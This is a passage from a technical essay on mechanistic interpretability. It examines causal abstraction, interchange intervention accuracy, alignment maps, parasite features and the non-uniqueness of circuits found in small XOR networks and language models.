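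|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

A gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high voltage means "true" and an OR gate if low voltage does. The voltages give no reason to prefer either reading, so Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes.

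This ambiguity is much more limited than in the rock example, because the table of voltages is a hypothesis that measurements could refute, and the labels have to stay the same throughout. It also doesn't affect every function. A NOT gate, or any circuit made only of NOT gates, computes the same function when the labels are swapped.

This ambiguity looks harmless for neural networks, because the tokens already fix the meaning of a language model's inputs and outputs, and only the values in between can be relabelled. Swapping two labels turns the AND reading of an internal part into the OR reading, so the two readings don't conflict in the way that the two XOR procedures do.

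### Causal abstraction step by step

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's condition precise enough to test. It requires that matching interventions on an algorithm and a network have matching results. The researcher writes the algorithm and the network each as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding its variable at a chosen value.

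Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. If the objects are A1 and A2 in one pair and A3 and A4 in the other, the obvious algorithm sets B1 to 1 if A1 equals A2, sets B2 to 1 if A3 equals A4, and answers 1 if B1 equals B2. Each of these three comparisons is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal.

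Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1. Then B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the answer is 0. If the input is instead 0, 1, 1, 1, then B1 is 0. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the first input (the base) but gives B1 the value it has on the second (the source). B1 and B2 are now both 0, so the algorithm's answer changes to 1.

The experimenter then does the same to the network. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons together correspond to B1. One computes A1 − A2 and the other A2 − A1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both are zero when the inputs match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. Copying both neurons' values from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer to 1, and it does. A second layer of neurons corresponds to no variable in the algorithm, which the definition allows.

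Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers often take a high score as proof of the mechanism. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) treats high IIA as meaning that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. But the score is an average, so it doesn't show which inputs the failures come from. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by linking two inputs whenever swaps between them succeed in both directions, then separating the groups of inputs the algorithm explains from those it doesn't.

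Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-built one. A variable may correspond to a mixture of many neurons, such as the sum of two activations, so that swapping any single neuron moves only part of it. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others developed, looks for the right mixture:

1. The researcher picks an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer and token position in the network, and a number of dimensions *k* for the variable to occupy.
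2. A rotation *R* re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. If *h* is the original list of activations, *Rh* is the new one.
3. For a base and a source input, the program replaces *k* coordinates of *Rh*(base) with those of *Rh*(source), applies the reverse rotation *R*⁻¹, and lets the network finish its run.
4. Gradient descent adjusts *R*, and leaves the network's own weights alone, until the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.
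5. The researcher measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

The alignment map is the function that re-expresses the activations. It can be any reversible function, including a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that swapping individual neurons is the special case in which the map leaves the activations unchanged. On the two-pairs task, Geiger and others could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but they could after rotating the activations.

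A successful match between an algorithm and a network shows more about what the network computes than about which parts compute it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without establishing where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* observes, in setting up its comparison of different models, that the map between even one algorithm and one network may not be unique.

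### Redrawing the variables

If researchers may re-express a system's variables before comparing it with an algorithm, they need to know how far they may go. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with another logic circuit for the two-pairs task, here named the one-step circuit to distinguish it from the pairwise circuit, which has B1 and B2. In the one-step circuit, D1 compares A1 with A2, D2 works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. D1 is idle, since nothing later depends on it.

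We can define new variables for the one-step circuit by setting B1 to D1, and B2 to 1 when D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. D1 records whether the first pair matches and D2 records whether the two pairs show the same relation, so B2 records whether the second pair matches. The new variables therefore have the same values as B1 and B2 in the pairwise circuit on every input. We can also recover D1 and D2 from them.

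Every intervention on the pairwise circuit also has a counterpart in the one-step circuit with the same effect, but these counterparts are strange because they can require changing a rule as well as fixing a value. To "set B1 to 1", the experimenter has to hold D1 at 1 and also change D2's rule so that it compares only A3 and A4. Holding D1 alone would not change the output.

Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, whether the one-step circuit implements the pairwise algorithm depends on which re-descriptions of the circuit's variables we allow. They call a reversible re-description of a system's variables a translation. A system implements an algorithm, relative to a class of translations, if some translation in that class turns the system into one whose variables can be grouped to give the algorithm. A network may implement one algorithm if the class contains only rotations, and many more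 if it contains every reversible function.

They admit that many people will feel that the one-step circuit does not really run the pairwise algorithm. They attribute this feeling to a sense of what makes a good explanation, and prefer to reserve "implementation" for the permissive notion. But a simpler reason for the feeling is that deleting D1 from the one-step circuit changes no answer, whereas deleting B1 from the pairwise circuit breaks it. Ordinary ablation therefore distinguishes the two circuits, and the difference disappears only if the experimenter may rewrite D2's rule as part of an intervention on B1.

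### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens with no restriction on the alignment map except reversibility. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts meet this condition, because each is a finite string from a finite vocabulary.
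- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network choose that output without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

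Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network. Each one has an alignment map with an IIA of 100%, even when the experimenter swaps several variables at once. The result requires that real inputs can produce the swapped values, which is the case in practice.

The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights meets the condition about different inputs with probability one. Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, which would violate the condition about outputs, but this seems rare.

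The proof relies on there being far more possible activations than inputs. Suppose a layer has to represent B1. The map first assigns new coordinates to every set of activations that arises in that layer before any swap there, so that no two sets share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many such sets but uncountably many real numbers. Any one coordinate is then enough to identify the whole input, so the coordinate for B1 determines B1 and the spare coordinate determines everything else.

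The experimenter then replaces B1's coordinate with the one from a source input. The result has the source's serial number in one place and the base's in the others, which never happens in an ordinary run. These numbers determine the algorithm's answer after the swap. Because the combination is new, it can be converted back into any activations not yet in use, so the conversion is defined to give activations from which the network produces that answer. Such activations are always available, because uncountably many settings produce each answer and only countably many are in use.

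The map therefore contains the algorithm, because whoever builds the map has to know what the algorithm would output for each mixture of base and source inputs. The network contributes little beyond its last steps from activations to output. A large enough network that computes XOR would pass the test for either of the two XOR procedures, regardless of which one it had learned. The theorem shows that passing this test, with this much freedom in the map, is no evidence for either procedure. It does not show that the network runs both, or that there is no fact about which one it runs.

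The theorem is about computations. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether anyone could find the map from a limited number of examples. A separate theorem, based on the subset-sum problem (choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total), is about sets of edges.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

They therefore tried to learn such maps. On a version of the two-pairs task, they compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one (in effect a rotation), and a non-linear one built as a reversible neural network. In a small trained network, IIA with the linear maps fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that this layer no longer contains the comparisons. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex non-linear map still scored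 over 80% on a yes-or-no task where guessing would score about 50%.

In their most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose which algorithm a network would use. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are each true when a certain pair of inputs matches. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" and checks whether either is true. A second computes "P or R" and checks whether that and Q are both true. The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm by making particular neurons hold the values "P and Q" and "Q and R". With linear maps, the first algorithm scored 100% and the second about 75%. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm, the first scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, the gap almost vanished in both cases, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm they had trained the network to use.

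They then tested the IOI task in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Their algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses this to pick the name to output. Of the four model sizes they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learn the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was near perfect at every stage of training, although the model only starts to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps were near perfect only once that model was fully trained.

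Strictly, the theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. They can pass because IIA counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model produces its usual output, which is often wrong. Checking the unaltered runs would expose an untrained model, but it would not show that someone had attributed the wrong algorithm to a trained model, because that model's unaltered answers are right.

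The maps could not always be learned. An algorithm for the two-pairs task whose only internal variable is a copy of the first object stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for it. Geiger and colleagues find this more reassuring than they should. They write that the maps in these experiments resisted learning even with multi-layered reversible networks, but that is mainly true of this one algorithm, and the maps for most of the others were learnable.

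### Charging for complexity

One could reply that using a map that contains the whole algorithm is cheating, and that a good score should count for less the more complicated the map is. The Pythia results give this some support. As training went on, simpler maps sufficed, until non-linear maps with only one or two layers aligned perfectly. The simplest map that works therefore seems to depend on what the network has learned.

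Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and they point out that earlier interpretability research on probes failed to resolve the same problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well the probe memorises arbitrary labels or how short a description of it could be, but never agreed on one. Penalising complex maps would also require a measure of complexity, and a map that needs few layers in one architecture may need many in another.

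Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy avoids part of this problem. If an algorithm needs a much simpler map in the trained network than in the untrained one, then training has done something that the map alone does not explain. This conclusion does not require a fixed threshold. But we cannot use the comparison to choose between two algorithms that need equally simple maps.

### Allowing only linear maps

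In practice, most researchers allow only linear maps, which rules out the construction in the theorem. Almost any rotation could assign the serial numbers, but the proof also requires converting each mixture of base and source back into activations that give the desired answer. A linear map cannot choose these activations case by case, because its values at a few points fix its values everywhere else. The restriction also worked in the experiment with P, Q and R. Researchers justify it with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions in activation space. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks sometimes use non-linear codes, including one in which a vector's direction gives a symbol and its size gives the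 symbol's position.

Assuming linearity is risky when linearity is also what is being tested. Sutter and colleagues found that the linear maps' scores rose with the Pythia model's ability. They were inclined to see this as support for the hypothesis, but could not give an argument for that intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

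Researchers had already disputed whether linear swaps can mislead. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described an effect they called an interpretability illusion. For example, a layer might have two activations, *u* and *v*. The first is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output but is dormant, staying at 0 on every ordinary input. An experimenter could take a masculine base at (−1, 0) and a feminine source at (1, 0), and replace only the base's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the source's. The source lies further along the diagonal, so the swap moves the base to (0, 1), which sets *v* to 1 and changes the output. This would make it look as if the network uses gender to choose its output, although it never does in normal operation.

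Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such interventions need not be illusions. According to the summary of the exchange in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Makelov's side objected that the swap exploits a direction that later layers ignore, and Wu's side answered that genuine representations often lie partly along such directions. Wu's side seems right, because one layer may write a feature in a direction that only partly lines up with the one a later layer reads, and the later layer then ignores part of the feature. So the use of an ignored direction is not enough to show that an intervention is an illusion.

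But Wu's reply does not refute the example with *u* and *v*. The problem there is that *v* never varies on ordinary inputs. If masculine sentences normally sat at (−1, −1) and feminine ones at (1, 1), the same diagonal swap would turn one ordinary state into the other and reveal a pathway that the network really uses. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by measuring *v* while the network runs without intervention.

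Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a version of the problem, the parasite feature, that this check can miss. In a parasite feature, the direction that controls the output is active in normal use, but for reasons unrelated to the feature. Their example is a false rule of English grammar in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". A competent model does not follow this rule, but it has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can connect the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject pushes the verb towards the plural.

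They proved that such a map exists whenever a layer contains a direction that separates the inputs into two groups and a direction that steers the output, provided that the groups are tight enough and far enough apart. The two directions can be unrelated. They needed stricter conditions for rotations, and the example with *u* and *v* suggests why. There, a rotation can shift *v* by at most half the distance between the two groups, while a general linear map can shift it by any amount.

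In experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough to impose the false grammar rule on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Rotations alone had some effect but did not align the rule consistently. Arithmetic is a more worrying case because carrying, unlike the grammar rule, is a plausible mechanism. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and a published benchmark had suggested that language models might do the same. If Llama 3.1 8B has a carry variable, replacing its value with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations did not find such a variable, but searches using the slightly richer maps did.

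The carry variable that the map found appears not to be one the model uses to add. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the model's activations around the map's two-dimensional plane and found that the direction separating carrying from non-carrying sums was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by comparison, the two directions could be aligned. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which carrying a one would not do. Deleting the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Backup components could have made up for the loss. The model may also have a real carry variable in some non-linear form, so the result counts against this map more than against the algorithm.

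### Asking for answers on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. In their view, a permissive map is a good explanation of one fixed set of behaviours, because it lets the experimenter control the system exactly as the algorithm predicts. But people rarely want to explain only those behaviours. If we say that a child passes the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, we expect the child to pass with arrows too. A map made up of serial numbers gives us no reason to expect this, because it covers only inputs that have already been catalogued.

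They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would handle a changed version of its task. One such task was to judge whether a price lies between two others, and a changed version might give the price in Turkish lira. A test by Sutter and colleagues also favours this reply. Their main IOI experiment used new sentences in the test set but kept the same names. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained one, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly well.

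That is good evidence that testing on new names can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm the trained model uses, because Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm in that test, and another might have passed too. Researchers must also choose how new the inputs have to be. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

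Parasite features would probably pass a test with new words. The map for the false grammar rule needs only a direction that varies with gender, and that direction should respond to "duchess" as readily as to "woman". The model's behaviour without any intervention shows that the rule is false, since changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt does not change "is" to "are". The carry variable is harder to rule out, because an algorithm with a carry would produce the same sums as the model does without intervention.

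## Counting every valid explanation in very small networks

The theorem about alignment maps allowed far more flexible maps than most researchers use, so it doesn't show how many explanations pass the field's ordinary tests. In a network with only a few units, researchers can count them by listing every possible explanation and testing each one. Most of this work uses XOR, which is about the simplest function that needs a hidden layer (units between the inputs and the output).

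### A network that computes XOR twice

It is easy to build a network by hand that has two mechanisms for one task. Give it two inputs, *a* and *b*, and four hidden units. Two units compute OR and AND. A third, "*a* only", is 1 when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and a fourth, "*b* only", is 1 when *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. The network outputs 1 when

(OR − AND) + (*a* only) + (*b* only) > 0.3

| *a* | *b* | OR − AND | (*a* only) + (*b* only) | Total | Output |
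|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is XOR. If we zero-ablate "*a* only" and "*b* only", the total is OR − AND, which exceeds 0.3 on the same two rows. If we zero-ablate OR and AND instead, the remaining pair also gives the right answer on every row. So under zero ablation each pair is a perfectly faithful circuit with no unnecessary parts, though neither pair passes under mean ablation. The two circuits share no parts and follow different algorithms, which are the two XOR procedures described earlier.

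Ablating one unit at a time would be misleading in this network. Deleting OR, "*a* only" or "*b* only" changes no answer, but deleting AND changes the answer when both inputs are 1, because OR then pushes the output to 1. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that only AND matters, although one of the two faithful pairs does not contain it.

The two circuits do not contradict each other, since the network runs both procedures and adds the results. But the example shows that a circuit can be perfectly faithful and have no unnecessary parts without being the only such circuit or a complete explanation of the behaviour.

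### One circuit with two readings

Multiple explanations can arise without redundancy. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a commentary on the work of Méloux and colleagues, describes an XOR network that fails if any unit is deleted. Of its three hidden units, *h*₁ copies *a*, *h*₂ copies *b*, and *h*₃ computes AND. The output is 1 when *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ exceeds 0.5.

In the commentary, a professor asks two students to interpret this network. Alice notices that *h*₁ − *h*₃ is "*a* but not *b*" and that *h*₂ − *h*₃ is "*b* but not *a*". These two quantities add up to the output unit's input, so she concludes that it computes OR. Bob notices that 1 − *h*₃ is "not both" and that *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ is "at least one". His quantities add up to the same input plus 1, so the output is 1 only when both quantities are 1, and he concludes that the output unit computes AND.

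Restricting researchers to linear maps would not decide between the students. Both only add and subtract activations. If we swap either student's quantities between inputs, the network always gives the answer that student's algorithm predicts, so both have an IIA of 100%. Their accounts are essentially the same two XOR procedures as before, so neither is a more detailed version of the other.

*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective, but the example doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The network can also be described more plainly as adding its two inputs and subtracting their AND twice. This description matches the network unit by unit, and regrouping the sum gives both Alice's and Bob's accounts. The choice between their accounts arises only because they have to express the sum as logic gates.

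### Four searches through trained networks

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in networks that had learned XOR by training. They divide interpretability research into two strategies. Researchers who follow the "where-then-what" strategy find a circuit and then work out what it computes, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Researchers who follow "what-then-where" start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as users of distributed alignment search do. Each strategy has two steps at which several answers could turn up, so there were four searches:

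1. They tested the subsets of the network and kept every circuit that reproduced its behaviour without error.
2. For each of those circuits, they tried the possible ways to read its units as logic gates, and kept the readings that matched the units' activations consistently.
3. They took candidate algorithms, each an arrangement of gates that computes XOR, and checked whether more than one aligned with the network.
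4. For each algorithm, they tried the possible ways to assign its gates to places in the network, and kept the assignments with perfect IIA.

None of the searches gave a unique answer. One XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations in total. Starting from the algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings for two candidates, all of them minimal, meaning that they used no more of the network than necessary.

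Some of these numbers are more worrying than others. The 85 circuits show only that different parts can produce the right outputs. The interpretations concern what the parts compute, but some may differ only in situations that never arise. In the hand-built network, for example, "*a* only" and "*b* only" are never both 1, so the activations on ordinary inputs fit an output unit that combines them with either OR or XOR. An intervention that forces both units to 1 shows that OR is correct, because the output is 1. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they had already passed a test of this kind.

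As the layers widened from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 on one count and from 8 to 3,700 on another. Multiple explanations remained after longer training and with added noise. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, lowered the counts but still left multiple explanations.

Some of the growth with width is unsurprising, because each extra unit multiplies the number of candidates. The fall with extra tasks is more informative, because it suggests that many of the explanations depend on spare capacity, which shrinks when a network's units are used for other tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at a 2026 conference, supports part of this. In small networks trained on Boolean tasks, wider hidden layers again came with many more equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks led to networks with a single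 causal pathway and increasingly redundant circuits, so the long list of circuits in those networks would overstate the number of mechanisms.

### Whether the counts apply to larger models

One could object that a network with more units than XOR needs is bound to contain duplicates, and that this has little to do with language models. Language models are much wider than these networks, which should mean more explanations, but they also learn many more tasks, which should mean fewer. Nobody can tell which effect is larger by extrapolating from five units and four tasks.

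Méloux and colleagues took a step towards larger networks by training one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and found 3,209 valid circuits. A network that takes whole images as input has far too many possible circuits to test them all, so this count must come from a restricted set of candidates. It shows that having many valid circuits is not limited to networks that compute logic gates, though classifying digits is still an easy task.

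Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made exhaustive testing possible in language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each question took two steps. To name the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons for each question and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "France". This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

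Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing the answer rarely required the whole group, and the smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it was confident.

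That is good evidence that these groups of neurons are not indivisible units, but weaker evidence that language models contain rival mechanisms. The rest of the model kept running, and neurons that can push a model towards "France" need not be the ones that normally produce "Paris". The pattern with confidence may also follow mostly from arithmetic. Yavuz found that the neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects, so when a small total effect is enough to change the answer, it is easy to split the group into two parts that can each change it.

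### Circuits on their own and near-duplicates

Another objection to the 85 circuits is that Méloux and colleagues ran each one as a standalone network. A circuit might compute XOR by itself but do something else when the other units are present. In the hand-built network, for example, AND, "*a* only" and "*b* only" together compute XOR, and removing AND from that circuit changes nothing. In the full network, removing AND gives the wrong answer for (1, 1) because OR is also running.

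This objection is a serious problem for any claim that each of the 85 circuits is a mechanism the network uses. It does not affect the 159 mappings in the same way, because interchange interventions swap values while the whole network runs. So the objection reduces the number of explanations but still leaves more than one.

Discounting near-duplicates reduces the count further. In the hand-built network, 6 of the 16 subsets of the four hidden units compute XOR under zero ablation. Four contain OR and AND, with or without each of the other two units, and the remaining two contain "*a* only" and "*b* only", with or without AND. Only the two original pairs have no surplus unit, so the six circuits represent two algorithms. The 85 circuits in the trained network might likewise reduce to a handful of algorithms. Two candidate algorithms both aligned with that network, which suggests that the circuits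 would not reduce to one.

Studies of larger models disagree on how much duplicates matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that non-identifiability persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they regard the differing circuits as interchangeable versions of one computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analyst's choices and reported that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

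### Choosing the simplest circuit

If many circuits pass, preferring the smallest can still select different circuits, depending on what "smallest" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six parts. Part *v*₁ copies *x*₂, *v*₂ and *v*₃ both copy *x*₁, *v*₄ and *v*₅ both compute the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *v*₆ is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR. Because the duplicates cancel, the output is always *x*₂.

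| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller faithful circuit lies inside it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere is smaller | *v*₁ |

The circuit of *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ shows why it isn't enough to check parts one at a time. Removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone leaves a stray *x*₁ in the output, so both look necessary, but removing them together leaves the output correct. In their minimality check for IOI, Wang and colleagues removed a head along with a chosen set of other heads, partly to avoid this kind of mistake.

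Even requiring subset-minimality leaves five circuits in this network. One is *v*₁ alone, and the other four each pair one copy of *x*₁ with one copy of the XOR. The four pairs are near-duplicates that recover *x*₂ from *x*₁ and the XOR, whereas *v*₁ copies *x*₂.

Only cardinal minimality gives a unique circuit here, and it would not give one for the hand-built XOR network, where no single unit computes XOR and the two pairs tie for smallest. Even when the smallest circuit is unique, it may not be the one the network uses. Five of the six parts of Hadad and colleagues' network are active (*v*₆ is always 0), and although *v*₁ is easier to describe, it is no more responsible for the output than the other four.

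Researchers could instead try to train networks that have only one explanation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* tested this with L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards zero, and with orthogonalisation, which discourages units from duplicating one another. Both correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and others suggest why preferring simple explanations might fail. They distinguish underspecification, where the observations are too limited to tell explanations apart, from overdetermination, where the network itself has several causes that are each sufficient. Restricting the allowed explanations, for instance to minimal ones, helps with underspecification, but overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions. The hand-built XOR network is overdetermined, so preferring small circuits there rules out the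 complete account in favour of two partial ones.

### Choosing by behaviour and by intervention

A 2026 series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tried to find the best circuit in a tiny XOR network by adding one test after another. Several sets of units gave perfect answers on the four standard inputs. The series concentrated on two of them, numbered 34 and 44, and first compared their outputs on noisy inputs and on values far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), for which the sensible answer is still 1. Neither test separated the two circuits clearly.

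The same tests showed clearer but inconsistent differences in a network trained without noise. Circuit 44 handled noise better, while circuit 47 did better on distant inputs. Training on four exact points barely constrains what a network does elsewhere, so these tests measure how well a circuit copies largely accidental behaviour. A circuit that copies this behaviour describes that particular network better, but it may reveal little about how the network computes XOR.

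*Poking and Editing the Circuits* reports interventions on individual units. With a unit inside the circuit set to another of its normal values, circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 did. More extreme values were uninformative, probably because they pushed the units to the limits of their range, where most circuits behave alike. Changing units outside the circuit to other normal values had little effect, as it should if those units are irrelevant, but setting them to extreme values changed the full network's output for every circuit tested.

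Circuit 34's narrow lead under normal values is more relevant to how the network works than that last result. Almost any connected unit will affect the output if an experimenter makes its value large enough, even if the unit has no noticeable effect in normal operation.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports a more decisive comparison. The experimenters treated each circuit as one block and the rest of the network as another, and exchanged clean and corrupted values between them. Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only Circuit 34 got the highest scores for completeness and independence. A circuit is incomplete if the other units can restore the answer without it, and it is not independent if it needs those units to keep the answer right.

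So there was a winner among the sets of units. But each set can have several versions with different edges, and every top version of circuit 34 scored the same. Some of those versions were not contained in one another, so the experimenters could not simply choose the innermost one. These tests cannot show whether the remaining differences are trivial, involving edges that carry almost nothing, or are differences in how the circuit computes XOR. The result also comes from one small network and four inputs, and a network with two independent mechanisms might have had no winner.

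Neither pair in the hand-built network is complete, because whichever pair we corrupt, the other still has the information it needs to compute XOR. Adding a third unit does not fully solve this, because every faithful circuit smaller than the whole network leaves out a unit that can restore the right answer on some input. For example, if we give OR, AND and "*a* only" their values from (0, 0) while the input is (0, 1), "*b* only" still pushes the output to 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that faithfulness, completeness and minimality cannot always be satisfied together. Here, completeness on every input requires all four units, while minimality allows only two.

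### Guarantees instead of samples

All of these tests use a limited number of inputs and interventions, so two circuits that tie might perform differently on tests that nobody ran. Hadad and colleagues address this with software that proves properties of neural networks. They use it to certify that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. They can also certify that this holds for any values of the excluded parts within the range they can reach.

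This is much stricter than ordinary testing. On four image datasets, circuits from a standard sampling-based search met the requirement on inputs only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time. The certified circuits always met it and were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons instead of 13 on MNIST. A researcher who adopted this standard would therefore reject many circuits that look perfect on sampled inputs.

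Hadad and colleagues also proved that if a circuit must be robust both to changes in the input and to changes in the excluded parts, then under certain conditions on the allowed ranges, adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit. A simple greedy search then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Under ordinary tests, adding a part can break a faithful circuit, so a greedy search can stop while the circuit still has surplus parts. In the hand-built network, "*a* only" and "*b* only" compute XOR, but adding OR makes the answer to (1, 1) wrong. A greedy search that tests AND first keeps it, then deletes OR, and finishes with a three-unit circuit in which AND does nothing.

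That guarantee rules out a smaller faithful circuit inside the circuit, but not a different one in the network, so searches that test the parts in different orders could still end with different circuits. However, the stricter standard can also leave only one faithful circuit to find. Suppose we apply it to the hand-built network and let the excluded units take the values they have on any of the four inputs. Neither pair passes, because on (0, 0) the excluded pair can take its values from (0, 1) and push the output to 1. Every circuit that leaves out OR, "*a* only" or "*b* only" fails in the same way. Leaving out AND fails on (1, 1), because AND's value from another input is 0 and nothing cancels OR. The only circuit that passes is the entire network, which correctly includes both procedures but leaves the researcher with as many units to explain as before.

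## Searching one language model repeatedly for different circuits

Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in very small networks, but a language model has too many to list. Researchers instead search the same model repeatedly and compare the circuits they find. The comparison is hard to interpret because language models often keep working after an experimenter removes a part they normally use.

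### Parts that compensate for an ablation

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked whether they had found every head that copies the right name in IOI. They knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads had taken over the copying, and Wang and colleagues identified eight of them by their direct effect after the knockout. Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like Name Mover Heads, and two attended equally to both names and copied both.

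Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not come to rely on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

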